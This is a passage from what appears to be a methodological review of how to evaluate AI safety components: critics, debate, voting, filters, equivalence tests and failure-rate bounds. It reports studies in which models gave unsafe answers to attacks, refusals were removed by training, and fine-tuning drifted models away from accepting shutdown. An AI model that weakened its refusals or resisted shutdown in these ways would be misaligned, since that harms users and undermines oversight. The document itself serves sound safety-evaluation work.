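Missing instructions explained another gain. An earlier study reported that revision raised the score from 44 to 67 on a writing test with strict requirements. When Huang and colleagues stated those requirements clearly in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 without revision and 75.1 with it. These models are old, but a study of a current critic can contain all three mistakes.

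### Debate and voting at equal cost

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) reports the largest recent comparison, which tested 23 open models on mathematics, general knowledge and common sense. It compared three copies of a model debating for three rounds with a vote over nine independent answers. Averaged over four tests, accuracy was 80.4 percent for a single answer, 84.4 for debate and 84.8 for voting. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as voting because each copy read the others' answers. Debating teams of different models scored 1.0 point below a vote among the same models, with a 95 percent interval from 0.5 to 1.6.

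Before the final analysis, debate appeared to score 1.8 points lower than voting. Ferreira and colleagues found that long debates had exceeded the models' context window, and the gap closed when they corrected this. They chose small models because the strongest ones already score too high on these tests for debate to add much, so their results provide little evidence about frontier models on difficult tasks.

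Results from other studies are mostly similar. *Debate or Vote* (2025) found that voting accounted for most of debate's gains on seven test sets. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), debate was only slightly better than voting on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out. The clearest exception is *MADIAVE* (2025), in which GPT-4o inferred unstated attributes of products. With ten calls each, debate scored 87.9 percent and voting 86.7, while a single answer scored 85.7. The comparison did not match token counts, which probably favoured debate.

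### When criticism adds information

Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, tested critics on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. One experiment used five models and 30 tasks that require specialist knowledge, each graded on a list of requirements. The researchers counted how many of the requirements missed in the first attempt the model met in its best later attempt:

| What the model received after a failure | Missed requirements repaired (percent) |
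|---|---|
| Nothing (independent attempts) | 36.5 |
| Its earlier answers and the fact that they had failed | 34.4 |
| Comments from a critic without the grading criteria | 36.8 |
| Comments from a critic with the grading criteria | 73.8 |

An ordinary critic was no more useful than trying again. A critic given the grading criteria was far better, but few products have a list of such criteria for each request. These figures also leave out requirements that the original answer met and the revision broke. Yen and colleagues found that many revisions that addressed all the feedback still failed for this reason.

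Programming suits critics better because tests can supply reliable information in actual use. Claude Sonnet 4.6's solve rate was 17 to 26 points higher when it could see its earlier attempts and knew they had failed than when it made the same number of independent attempts. For DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash, the difference was at most 3.3 points.

Training can also make a critic useful. In *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), agents in two simulated environments improved more with comments from a trained critic than with the same number of new attempts. *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained a verifier, a model that scores answers, and generated further answers only if the verifier judged the first two wrong. This method reached 77 percent accuracy with Qwen3-32B on a mathematics competition, using three-quarters as many tokens as voting.

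Revising with comments from even an untrained critic can work better than revising without comments. In *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) found that comments from a very small critic added 5 to 11 points over revision without comments on four tests of planning, summarizing, logic and programming. A critic about 50 times larger was only slightly better. Either the small critic's comments were good enough, or the reviser benefited from getting comments regardless of what they contained. An arm with shuffled comments could distinguish these explanations.

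The model that made the revisions mattered much more. In 12 of 30 configurations, the revised answers were worse on average than the drafts. Yang and colleagues examined 50 answers that the smallest reviser had made worse. In 41 of them, the reviser had damaged parts that were already correct, even though the critique was not misleading.

### Detecting a bad answer and improving it

A critic can recognise bad answers without improving the final ones. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) separates the steps. In the notation used above, its formula amounts to

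$$r = d \times c \qquad\text{and}\qquad s = f \times b$$

where $d$ is the share of wrong drafts that the critic rejects, $c$ the share of those that the revision makes right, $f$ the share of right drafts that the critic rejects, and $b$ the share of those that the revision makes wrong. If the pipeline ignores the critic's verdicts, as Chen's ignored its Verifier when ranking diseases, both rates are zero however good the detection is.

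Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, measured each step. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 100 olympiad mathematics problems once, and different reviewers then received the same solutions. It revised every rejected solution once. Before review, 52 of the 100 answers were right:

| | Reviewed by the same model | Reviewed by gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 41 of 48 | 27 of 48 |
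| Rejected wrong answers made right | 9 of 41 | 12 of 27 |
| Right answers rejected | 18 of 52 | 1 of 52 |
| Rejected right answers made wrong | 3 of 18 | 0 of 1 |
| Right answers after review | 58 | 64 |

The reviewer that caught more errors produced the smaller gain. It also rejected 18 right answers, a third of the total, and did little damage only because the answering model kept 15 of them. A model that follows criticism more readily might have lost more of them. The gain from gpt-oss-20b was significant (p = 0.0005) and the gain from self-review was not (p = 0.15), but the difference between the two gains was not significant (p = 0.24).

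The other model spoiled none of 52 answers, but the Wilson interval for its spoiling rate still extends to 7 percent, which would be enough to cancel the benefit for a model that starts at 80 percent accuracy. Tanveer also had no comparison arm in which the answering model solved each problem several times and voted. Review by gpt-oss-20b raised the average from 668 to 3,511 tokens per problem, enough for five attempts per problem in such an arm.

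Other studies also found a weakness in the correction step. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents that carry out computer tasks and found that 93 percent of the errors reported by the agents' own checks were real, but the agents fixed only 49 percent of those real errors. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), models revised wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones on one test, but their accuracy hardly changed.

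Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, found that 53 to 94 percent of changed answers were wrong after the change. Replacing one wrong answer with another leaves accuracy the same, and they report that fewer than 2 percent of the changes began with a right answer. Yet their smallest model's accuracy fell from 42 to 33 percent during debate, a larger drop than so few spoiled answers can explain. Part of the drop may come from answers that the scoring program could not read, which the study left out of its count of changes.

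A critic that shares the answering model's errors may not even detect unsafe drafts. If a model answers a harmful request because it fails to recognise the harm, a second copy will probably approve the answer for the same reason. The company should therefore measure detection on unsafe drafts from its own pipeline. A standard collection of harmful answers would include many that its model would never write, and the critic may detect those more easily.

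A model sometimes fails to correct an error in its own text that it would correct in someone else's. In an example from *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), a model left the statement that 1 + 1 is 3 uncorrected in its own answer, but corrected it when a user made the same claim. Presenting the draft as somebody else's work is therefore an easy variation to test before adding a second model.

### Direct tests of safety critics

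At least seven studies since 2025 have tested safety reviews by adding, removing or varying them. One is Gringras's, in which the review prompts lowered accuracy on some bias questions. Only Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2025), in *RedDebate*, appear to have compared criticism with both extra sampling and an equal number of tokens. They tested groups of three small open models, with LlamaGuard as the grader. For the group with Gemma-3-12B, the shares of unsafe answers in percent were:

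| Method | HarmBench | CoSafe |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 44.4 | 8.1 |
| Self-revision without rules | 37.0 | 7.9 |
| Self-critique with written safety rules | 8.3 | 11.2 |
| Debate with a questioner | 28.9 | 5.8 |

The written rules were far more effective than a second attempt on HarmBench, where the harmful requests are direct. On CoSafe, where they are hidden in a dialogue, self-critique did worse than no review.

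The debate figure averages three rounds, including the first drafts. The self-critique figure of 8.3 percent cannot include first drafts as unsafe as the single answers, because those drafts alone would add 14.8 points to a three-round average. Without the first drafts, the debate figure would fall to about 21 percent, still well above the self-critique figure.

The sampling control is weaker than it appears. On average, 42.7 percent of the answers in a set of five independent samples were unsafe, but that average should be about the same for any number of samples. Choosing a safe answer whenever the set contained one would have given an unsafe rate of 29.7 percent, about the same as debate. LlamaGuard, which also graded the answers, could have made that choice perfectly by the study's own measure.

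Asad and colleagues report that debate beat self-critique even when both used the same number of output tokens. However, debate did worse than self-critique on HarmBench when the debaters had no memory of lessons from earlier unsafe answers. The debaters in the equal-token comparison therefore apparently had this memory, and the gain may come from it. In some cases, Llama and Phi models that first replied safely gave unsafe answers in later rounds of debate.

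Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, removed four small models' tendency to refuse, then had them critique and rewrite their answers to 90 harmful prompts. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 often failed to detect the harm. Llama-3.1 often detected it but kept the harmful content and only added warnings. Some critiques even suggested ways to improve the harmful answer. The two Llama-based models still became considerably safer, but the revision prompt for every model, unlike the first prompt, included an instruction to refuse harmful questions, which might have made them safer without a critique.

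The other studies are narrower. *Statutory AI* (2026) compared critics using general principles with critics using the relevant articles of law, and both of its model judges favoured the legal version. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that most of the improvement came from the first round of criticism. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) added safety reviews to a research agent one at a time. The check on requests raised the defence success rate from 32 to 45 percent, and the later reviews together raised it to 54 percent. The check on requests may have contributed more partly because it was added first.

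*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trained an agent with and without an explicit safety check before it acts. Without the check, refusals of harmful tasks fell from 87 to 59 percent, well outside the range across six training runs of the full system. The harm score rose only from 0.09 to 0.12, and the paper does not list that rise among its robust differences. Many of the tasks the agent no longer refused apparently led to little harm.

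## How much evidence a claim about a safety component needs

The company's paired test on 200 harmful requests is fair evidence that the filter prevented some unsafe answers in that test, but it gives almost no evidence about how the product will behave with its users. The table lists six claims a company might make about a safety component and the minimum evidence that would support each.

| Claim | Minimum design | What often falls short |
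|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers fell on this test | Both arms on the same requests, with an interval for the paired difference | One run per arm and no interval |
| The component caused the fall | Arms that differ only in the component, run side by side, with a null comparison and human grades from both arms | A comparison of the product before and after an update |
| No meaningful loss of usefulness | A non-inferiority test on harmless requests, with a margin chosen in advance | A difference that is not significant |
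| The effect holds across models and wordings | Several models and wordings, chosen in advance, with a result for each | An average over all of them |
| The effect holds against adaptive users | Attackers who can adjust to the component, with a stated limit on their effort, tested on both arms | A fixed list of old attacks |
| The failure rate in use is below a stated limit | An upper confidence bound from independent requests typical of real use, then monitoring | No failures in a few hundred tests |

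*EvalSafetyGap* notes that a study can give strong evidence of an effect but weak evidence that the effect carries over to other models. The company needs to test only one model to claim that its filter helps that particular model. If it claims that the filter helps models in general, each model counts as one observation, so a significant result requires at least six models, just as it requires at least six changed requests.

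Averages are risky here because models' scores can move in opposite directions, as they did on Gringras's sycophancy test. Gringras estimated the reliability of a combined score from the four safety tests at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 0.88, and therefore advises against basing a deployment decision on one combined score.

For attacks, the survey *EvalSafetyGap* records the target model, the grader, the attacker's access and the number of attempts allowed. If a paper omits these details, the survey keeps only a narrower, qualitative version of that paper's claim.

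### Why a non-significant difference is not enough

Suppose the company also runs its 200 harmless requests through both arms. The pipeline refuses 6 without the filter and 10 with it. It refuses seven requests only with the filter and three only without it. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.34, which is not enough evidence for the company to claim that the filter does not affect usefulness.

The Bonett-Price interval for the change in the false refusal rate runs from −1.4 to 5.3 percentage points, so the data do not show that the filter is harmless. It could refuse one harmless request in twenty that the pipeline would otherwise answer. A p-value above 0.05 means only that the test did not rule out a change of zero. A smaller test would be even less likely to rule it out, so if a company treated a non-significant result as proof that the filter does no harm, it could pass more easily by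 collecting less data.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on correct medical advice. The share of harmful requests the model refused fell from 87 to 79 percent, which was within the noise on a test of 35 requests. When Kaplan switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, the same training lowered refusals by 31 percentage points. Kaplan had not planned either comparison. The first alone could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the training was harmless.

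### Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the difference is too large to accept, and the data have to rule that out. A non-inferiority test does the same in one direction only, which suits a company that would not mind if its filter somehow reduced false refusals. The steps are:

1. Before collecting data, choose a margin $\Delta$, the smallest change that would matter.
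2. Measure the difference $d$ between the arms and its standard error $SE$.
3. For non-inferiority, check that the data rule out an increase as large as the margin:

$$\frac{\Delta - d}{SE} > 1.645$$

4. For equivalence, also check that they rule out a decrease that large:

$$\frac{d + \Delta}{SE} > 1.645$$

Each check is a one-sided test at the 0.05 level, so statisticians call the equivalence version "two one-sided tests". It gives the same result as checking whether the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$. The interval is 90 percent because each side leaves out 5 percent.

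Suppose the company had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 3 points in false refusals. Its measured increase is 2.0 points with a standard error of 1.7, so the first ratio is 0.6, far below 1.645. The 90 percent interval extends to 4.8 points. The company should report that it has shown neither that the filter increases false refusals nor that any increase is acceptably small.

The closer the true increase is to the margin, the more harmless requests it takes to show that a component meets the standard. If 5 percent of requests change outcome and the margin is 3 points, reaching 80 percent power takes about 340 requests when the true increase is zero, 770 when it is 1 point and 3,070 when it is 2 points.

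Researchers have to choose a margin by judging its consequences, because no formula supplies it. A margin of three percentage points allows up to 30,000 extra refusals per million harmless requests. A margin that suits one outcome can be far too wide for another. Gringras used 2 points for tests on which about a quarter of direct answers counted as unsafe. For a pipeline with an unsafe-answer rate of 1 percent, the same margin would accept a change that almost tripled the rate.

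A difference can be statistically significant and still pass an equivalence test. Two of Gringras's scaffolds produced small average drops that did both. An equivalence test on the average can miss a large drop on one kind of question.

### Two instruments with known precision

An equivalence test can pass because the experiment could not have detected a change. For example, a grader that marked every answer as safe would make any two arms look equivalent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) guarded against this before running any model. It simulated its main statistic with no effect and with a planted effect of known size, to check that the test detected only the planted one. One simulation showed that a simple alternative comparison would have found an effect that was not there.

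Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, built similar checks into an experiment on whether techniques that make a model cheaper to run also make its answers worse. A model judge rated each answer from 1 to 7. Kaplan set the margin at 0.3 points before the run and used 220 prompts.

Two null comparisons checked for false effects. The first compared two ordinary runs of the unmodified model and found a difference of −0.05 points (interval −0.18 to 0.08). The second used a technique that provably leaves the model's output distribution unchanged but runs through the same complicated software as the techniques under test. During development, this comparison exposed two bugs that would otherwise have looked like losses of quality.

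Kaplan used two positive controls to check that the instrument could detect real damage. These were shortcuts that had lowered scores by 0.59 and 1.05 points in an earlier experiment, and Kaplan registered both figures as predictions. The instrument detected both losses and ranked them correctly by size, but they were about twice as large as predicted. Kaplan attributes the gap to a change in how the model sampled its answers and to the addition of harder problems.

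With these checks, the test results are informative. Storing the model's numbers in 4 bits instead of 16 passed the equivalence test, but 3 bits failed, with losses of 0.5 points on English prose, 0.9 on Chinese and 1.1 on multi-step mathematics. The design is weaker for single subjects, most of which had only 40 prompts. With that many prompts and average noise, a technique that changed nothing would pass the 0.3-point margin a little less than half the time.

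Kaplan suggests using the same design for safety filters, and the October paper on drift adapts it to a model's dispositions. These are stable tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests, accepting shutdown or declining to acquire more resources than a task needs. To produce drift of known strength, Kaplan trained copies of two small open models on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful. The main test used 30 questions about self-interest, each worded six ways, and Kaplan counted each question, rather than each wording, as one independent observation.

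Every version of a model answered every question twice. Among 40 such null comparisons, the 95 percent interval excluded zero in 2, which is what chance would produce. The positive control was a model trained only on harmful advice. It gave the acceptable answer 12 points less often than one trained only on correct advice, with an interval from 8 to 17 points. The table shows the change in that rate, in percentage points, for several training mixtures:

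| Share of harmful training answers | Qwen with reasoning | Qwen without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50 percent | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75 percent | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90 percent | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100 percent | −12.1 | −42.9 |

An equivalence result covers only the configuration tested. At 75 percent with reasoning on, the 90 percent interval lies within 3 points of zero, which by the usual standards is good evidence of no meaningful change. The same model drifted by 30 points when Kaplan switched its reasoning off. A company that turns reasoning down to save money therefore needs to repeat the test at the new setting.

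The drift paper follows its predecessor less closely on margins. Kaplan calculated the bounds after the experiments and compared them with a 5-point reference that had guided the planning but was not formally fixed beforehand. Publishing the smallest margin the data would pass is still useful because readers can compare it with their own, but it is weaker evidence than passing a margin set in advance, since anyone can choose a margin just wide enough after seeing the interval.

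The 3-point bound is also somewhat too narrow. Kaplan ran some versions on different servers, and the unmodified model's score varied by up to about 3 points between servers. The null comparisons don't include this variation because both runs of each version used the same server.

A positive control for the company's usefulness test would take almost no work. The company could take the stored results, mark a random 5 percent of the answered harmless requests as refused, and check how often the analysis detects the change. If it usually misses a loss of that size, finding no loss with the real filter provides little reassurance.

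### What zero failures can show

Suppose the company improves its filter and then gets no unsafe answers from 200 harmful requests. If the true unsafe-answer rate is $\theta$, the probability of $n$ clean results in a row is $(1-\theta)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

$$\theta_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 200 requests the bound is about 1.5 percent, so a test with no failures is compatible with a rate as high as one unsafe answer in 67 harmful requests. To support a limit of 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 trials with no failures. If one trial fails, it needs about 47,000 in total, and if two fail, about 63,000.

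A good pipeline can easily fail a test that allows no failures. If the true failure rate were 1 in 20,000, half the limit, 30,000 trials would still produce at least one failure 78 percent of the time. A larger test that allows a few failures passes good pipelines more often. With 105,000 trials and up to five failures allowed, the same pipeline would pass 57 percent of the time, and a pass would be equally strong evidence that the failure rate is below the limit.

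The trials have to be independent. If the 30,000 requests were rewordings of 300 originals, the bound could be as high as 1 percent.

The test requests also have to come from the population named in the claim. If 1 in 10,000 user requests is harmful, a random sample of 30,000 would contain about three harmful ones and provide almost no evidence about the filter. The company's original pipeline, which fails on 7 percent of harmful requests, would produce only 7 unsafe answers per million user requests, so it would meet a limit of 1 in 10,000 requests without a filter. A claim about a failure rate therefore needs to state whether the rate is per harmful request or per request of any kind. Even a low rate per harmful request gives limited protection against persistent users. Someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, has about a 10 percent chance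 of succeeding at least once.

The grader's errors also limit what the test can show. A grader with a specificity of 0.98 would wrongly flag about 600 of 30,000 safe answers, and people would have to read them all before the company could say the test found no unsafe answers. Missed unsafe answers are harder to deal with. If the grader misses a random 10 percent of them, the company needs about 33,000 trials instead of 30,000, but if it misses one kind of harm entirely, running more trials won't detect that harm.

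Messing found that the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent too small in two applications, one of them a safety test, because they left out the error from the choice of grader and wording. Extra requests do not reduce that error. Kaplan cites a method by Feng and colleagues (2026) for certifying that a failure rate is below a limit when the grader is imperfect.

### The case for a higher standard when harm is severe

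A false belief that a filter works can lead a company to release a product it would otherwise hold back. Let $q$ be the probability, given the evidence, that the filter does not work. Let $B$ be the benefit of releasing the product if it does and $L$ the loss if it does not. Release is worthwhile on average only if

$$(1-q)B > qL, \qquad\text{or}\qquad q < \frac{B}{B+L}$$

If the benefit is 1 million dollars and the loss is 20 million, $q$ has to be below about 5 percent. If the loss is 2 billion, $q$ has to be below 0.05 percent. The evidence required grows with the harm, which a fixed threshold of 0.05 does not account for.

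A p-value is also a poor guide to $q$. Suppose one in ten of the components that companies test works, each test has 80 percent power, and companies announce every significant improvement. Useless components produce a significant improvement 2.5 percent of the time, so about 22 percent of the announced successes are false. If half of all components worked, the share would be 3 percent. A surprising claim therefore needs a second, independent test even when the first was significant.

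When the potential harm is severe and a company wants to show that an update did not weaken its safeguards, missing a real change is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. Kaplan recommends higher statistical power for this kind of monitoring. Raising power from 80 to 95 percent requires about 1.7 times as many questions to detect a change of the same size.

A small test can show that a safety component has a large effect, but showing that the remaining risk is low takes more data. Anthropic's filters lowered the success rate of attacks on Claude from 86 to 4.4 percent. Ten attacks, each tried with and without the filters, would typically be enough to detect an effect of that size. If eight of them changed from successes to failures and none changed the other way, the p-value would be 0.008. But even if all ten failed against the filters, the upper bound on the remaining success rate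 would be 26 percent.

Cost is a more serious objection. Model calls are cheap, but a person who spends one minute on each of 30,000 answers needs 500 hours, and skilled attackers cost far more. Kaplan proposes publishing whatever precision the budget allowed. In the quality experiment, 220 prompts gave an interval of ±0.11 points. About 1,100 prompts would have narrowed it to ±0.05, and 70 would have been enough for ±0.2. A small company can then run a test it can afford and make a modest claim that the results support.

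With a strict threshold, a company also rejects more useful safeguards. If the company lowered its threshold from 0.05 to 0.005, the power of McNemar's large-sample test to detect an effect as large as the one it observed would fall from about 65 percent to about 32 percent. It would then reject a filter this good about two times in three. If the company drops rejected filters without replacing them, the stricter threshold, which was meant to protect users, leaves them with less protection.

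### Installing a component and claiming that it works

The last objection is strong because it concerns the decision to install a filter, which can be sensible even if the company cannot yet claim that the filter works. Suppose the product receives a million requests a month, 100 of them harmful, and each unsafe answer would cause 10,000 dollars in harm. If the filter works as measured, it prevents 4 unsafe answers a month. It also causes about 20,000 false refusals, which cost 10 cents each, and it costs 1,000 dollars to run.

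The company is sceptical and gives the filter only a 30 percent chance of working as measured, and otherwise no effect on safety. The expected monthly benefit is

$$0.3 \times 4 \times 10{,}000 - 20{,}000 \times 0.10 - 1{,}000 = 9{,}000 \text{ dollars}$$

The filter is therefore worth installing, as it would be with any chance of working above 7.5 percent. But the company should not publish the statement "our filter works", because it believes the statement is more likely false than true.

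The calculation changes if the company uses the filter to replace something else. Suppose it plans to stop a human review that costs 5,000 dollars a month and prevents 3 unsafe answers that the filter would not catch. The expected result is now a loss of 16,000 dollars a month, and the probability that the filter works has to exceed 70 percent before the switch pays:

| Decision | Probability needed if an unsafe answer costs 10,000 dollars | If it costs 1 million dollars |
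|---|---|---|
| Add the filter and keep the review | 7.5 percent | 0.075 percent |
| Add the filter and stop the review | 70 percent | 75 percent |

When the potential harm is more severe, adding a safety layer is much easier to justify, but relying on it is somewhat harder to justify. The argument for requiring stronger evidence therefore applies to replacing safeguards, releasing more dangerous models and reassuring the public, but is not a good reason to reject a low-overhead filter.

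Even so, adding a layer has little downside only if it does not change how people behave. A team that installs a filter on weak evidence may use it a year later as the reason to cancel the review, when nobody remembers how weak the evidence was. Recording the estimated probability and a date for a better test takes little effort and makes that mistake less likely.

The answer also depends on how accurate its inputs are. In this example, false refusals account for two-thirds of the filter's cost, and the company's interval for the change in false refusals runs from a small decrease to an increase of more than 50,000 a month. The company could measure this change quickly by switching the filter on for a random half of its users. Some harms, such as deaths, are hard to price, but a company that sets no price still makes the same trade-off when it chooses a threshold.

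### What official guidance asks for

Official texts describe how to measure models in some detail, but give much less detail on how to evaluate safety components. NIST has written that many evaluations of AI systems lack a precise statement of what was measured, let alone of whether the measurement is valid.

NIST's main guidance on benchmarks, AI 800-2, is voluntary and was published as a draft on 30 January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers how to define objectives, select benchmarks, run an evaluation, and analyse and report the results. The comment period closed on 31 March, and international guidance from July still cited the draft.

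NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), a finished report released in February 2026, says evaluators should state the quantity they are estimating, the statistical model they use and its assumptions. It demonstrates a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. On data from 22 AI models, this method gave narrower intervals than simple averages but required stronger assumptions. The difficulty estimates can also help evaluators find faulty questions.

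NAAIMES makes the most specific requests. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), it tells evaluators to report uncertainty, run several trials per item, check model graders against human judgements and, where possible, choose the number of items with a power analysis. It calls preregistration best practice. It also asks evaluators to record whether a model's safeguards were on or off and to justify the choice.

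As a rule of thumb, the document suggests using 70 to 80 percent of the items to tune prompts and settings and keeping 20 to 30 percent for the final test. In a small ablation, that could leave too few items for the test. A company with 200 harmful requests would have 40 to 60 left, too few for even a perfect filter to produce a significant result. A company testing a filter should therefore set aside enough requests for the final comparison first.

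NAAIMES also excludes safeguard testing and the interpretation of results from the document's scope. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), this is the network's first best-practice document, so later ones may cover these topics.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI sets commitments for companies that sign it. According to the NAAIMES document, Appendix 3 of the code's Safety and Security Chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. For a filter, internal validity corresponds to the claim that the filter caused the fall in unsafe answers. External validity means that test results carry over to real conditions, which covers the claims about other models, adaptive users and failure rates in use.

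Newer American guidance is still in draft. NIST published a draft on evaluation, AI 200-2, in August 2026. On 24 November it released another, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until 22 February. (SI is short for super intelligence.) Uplift is how much better people can do something with a system's help than without it, for example with an ordinary internet search. For the most serious misuse, an uplift study can measure what a filter's developer cares about more closely than an unsafe-answer rate can, because an answer that a grader marks as harmful may give a would-be attacker no real help.
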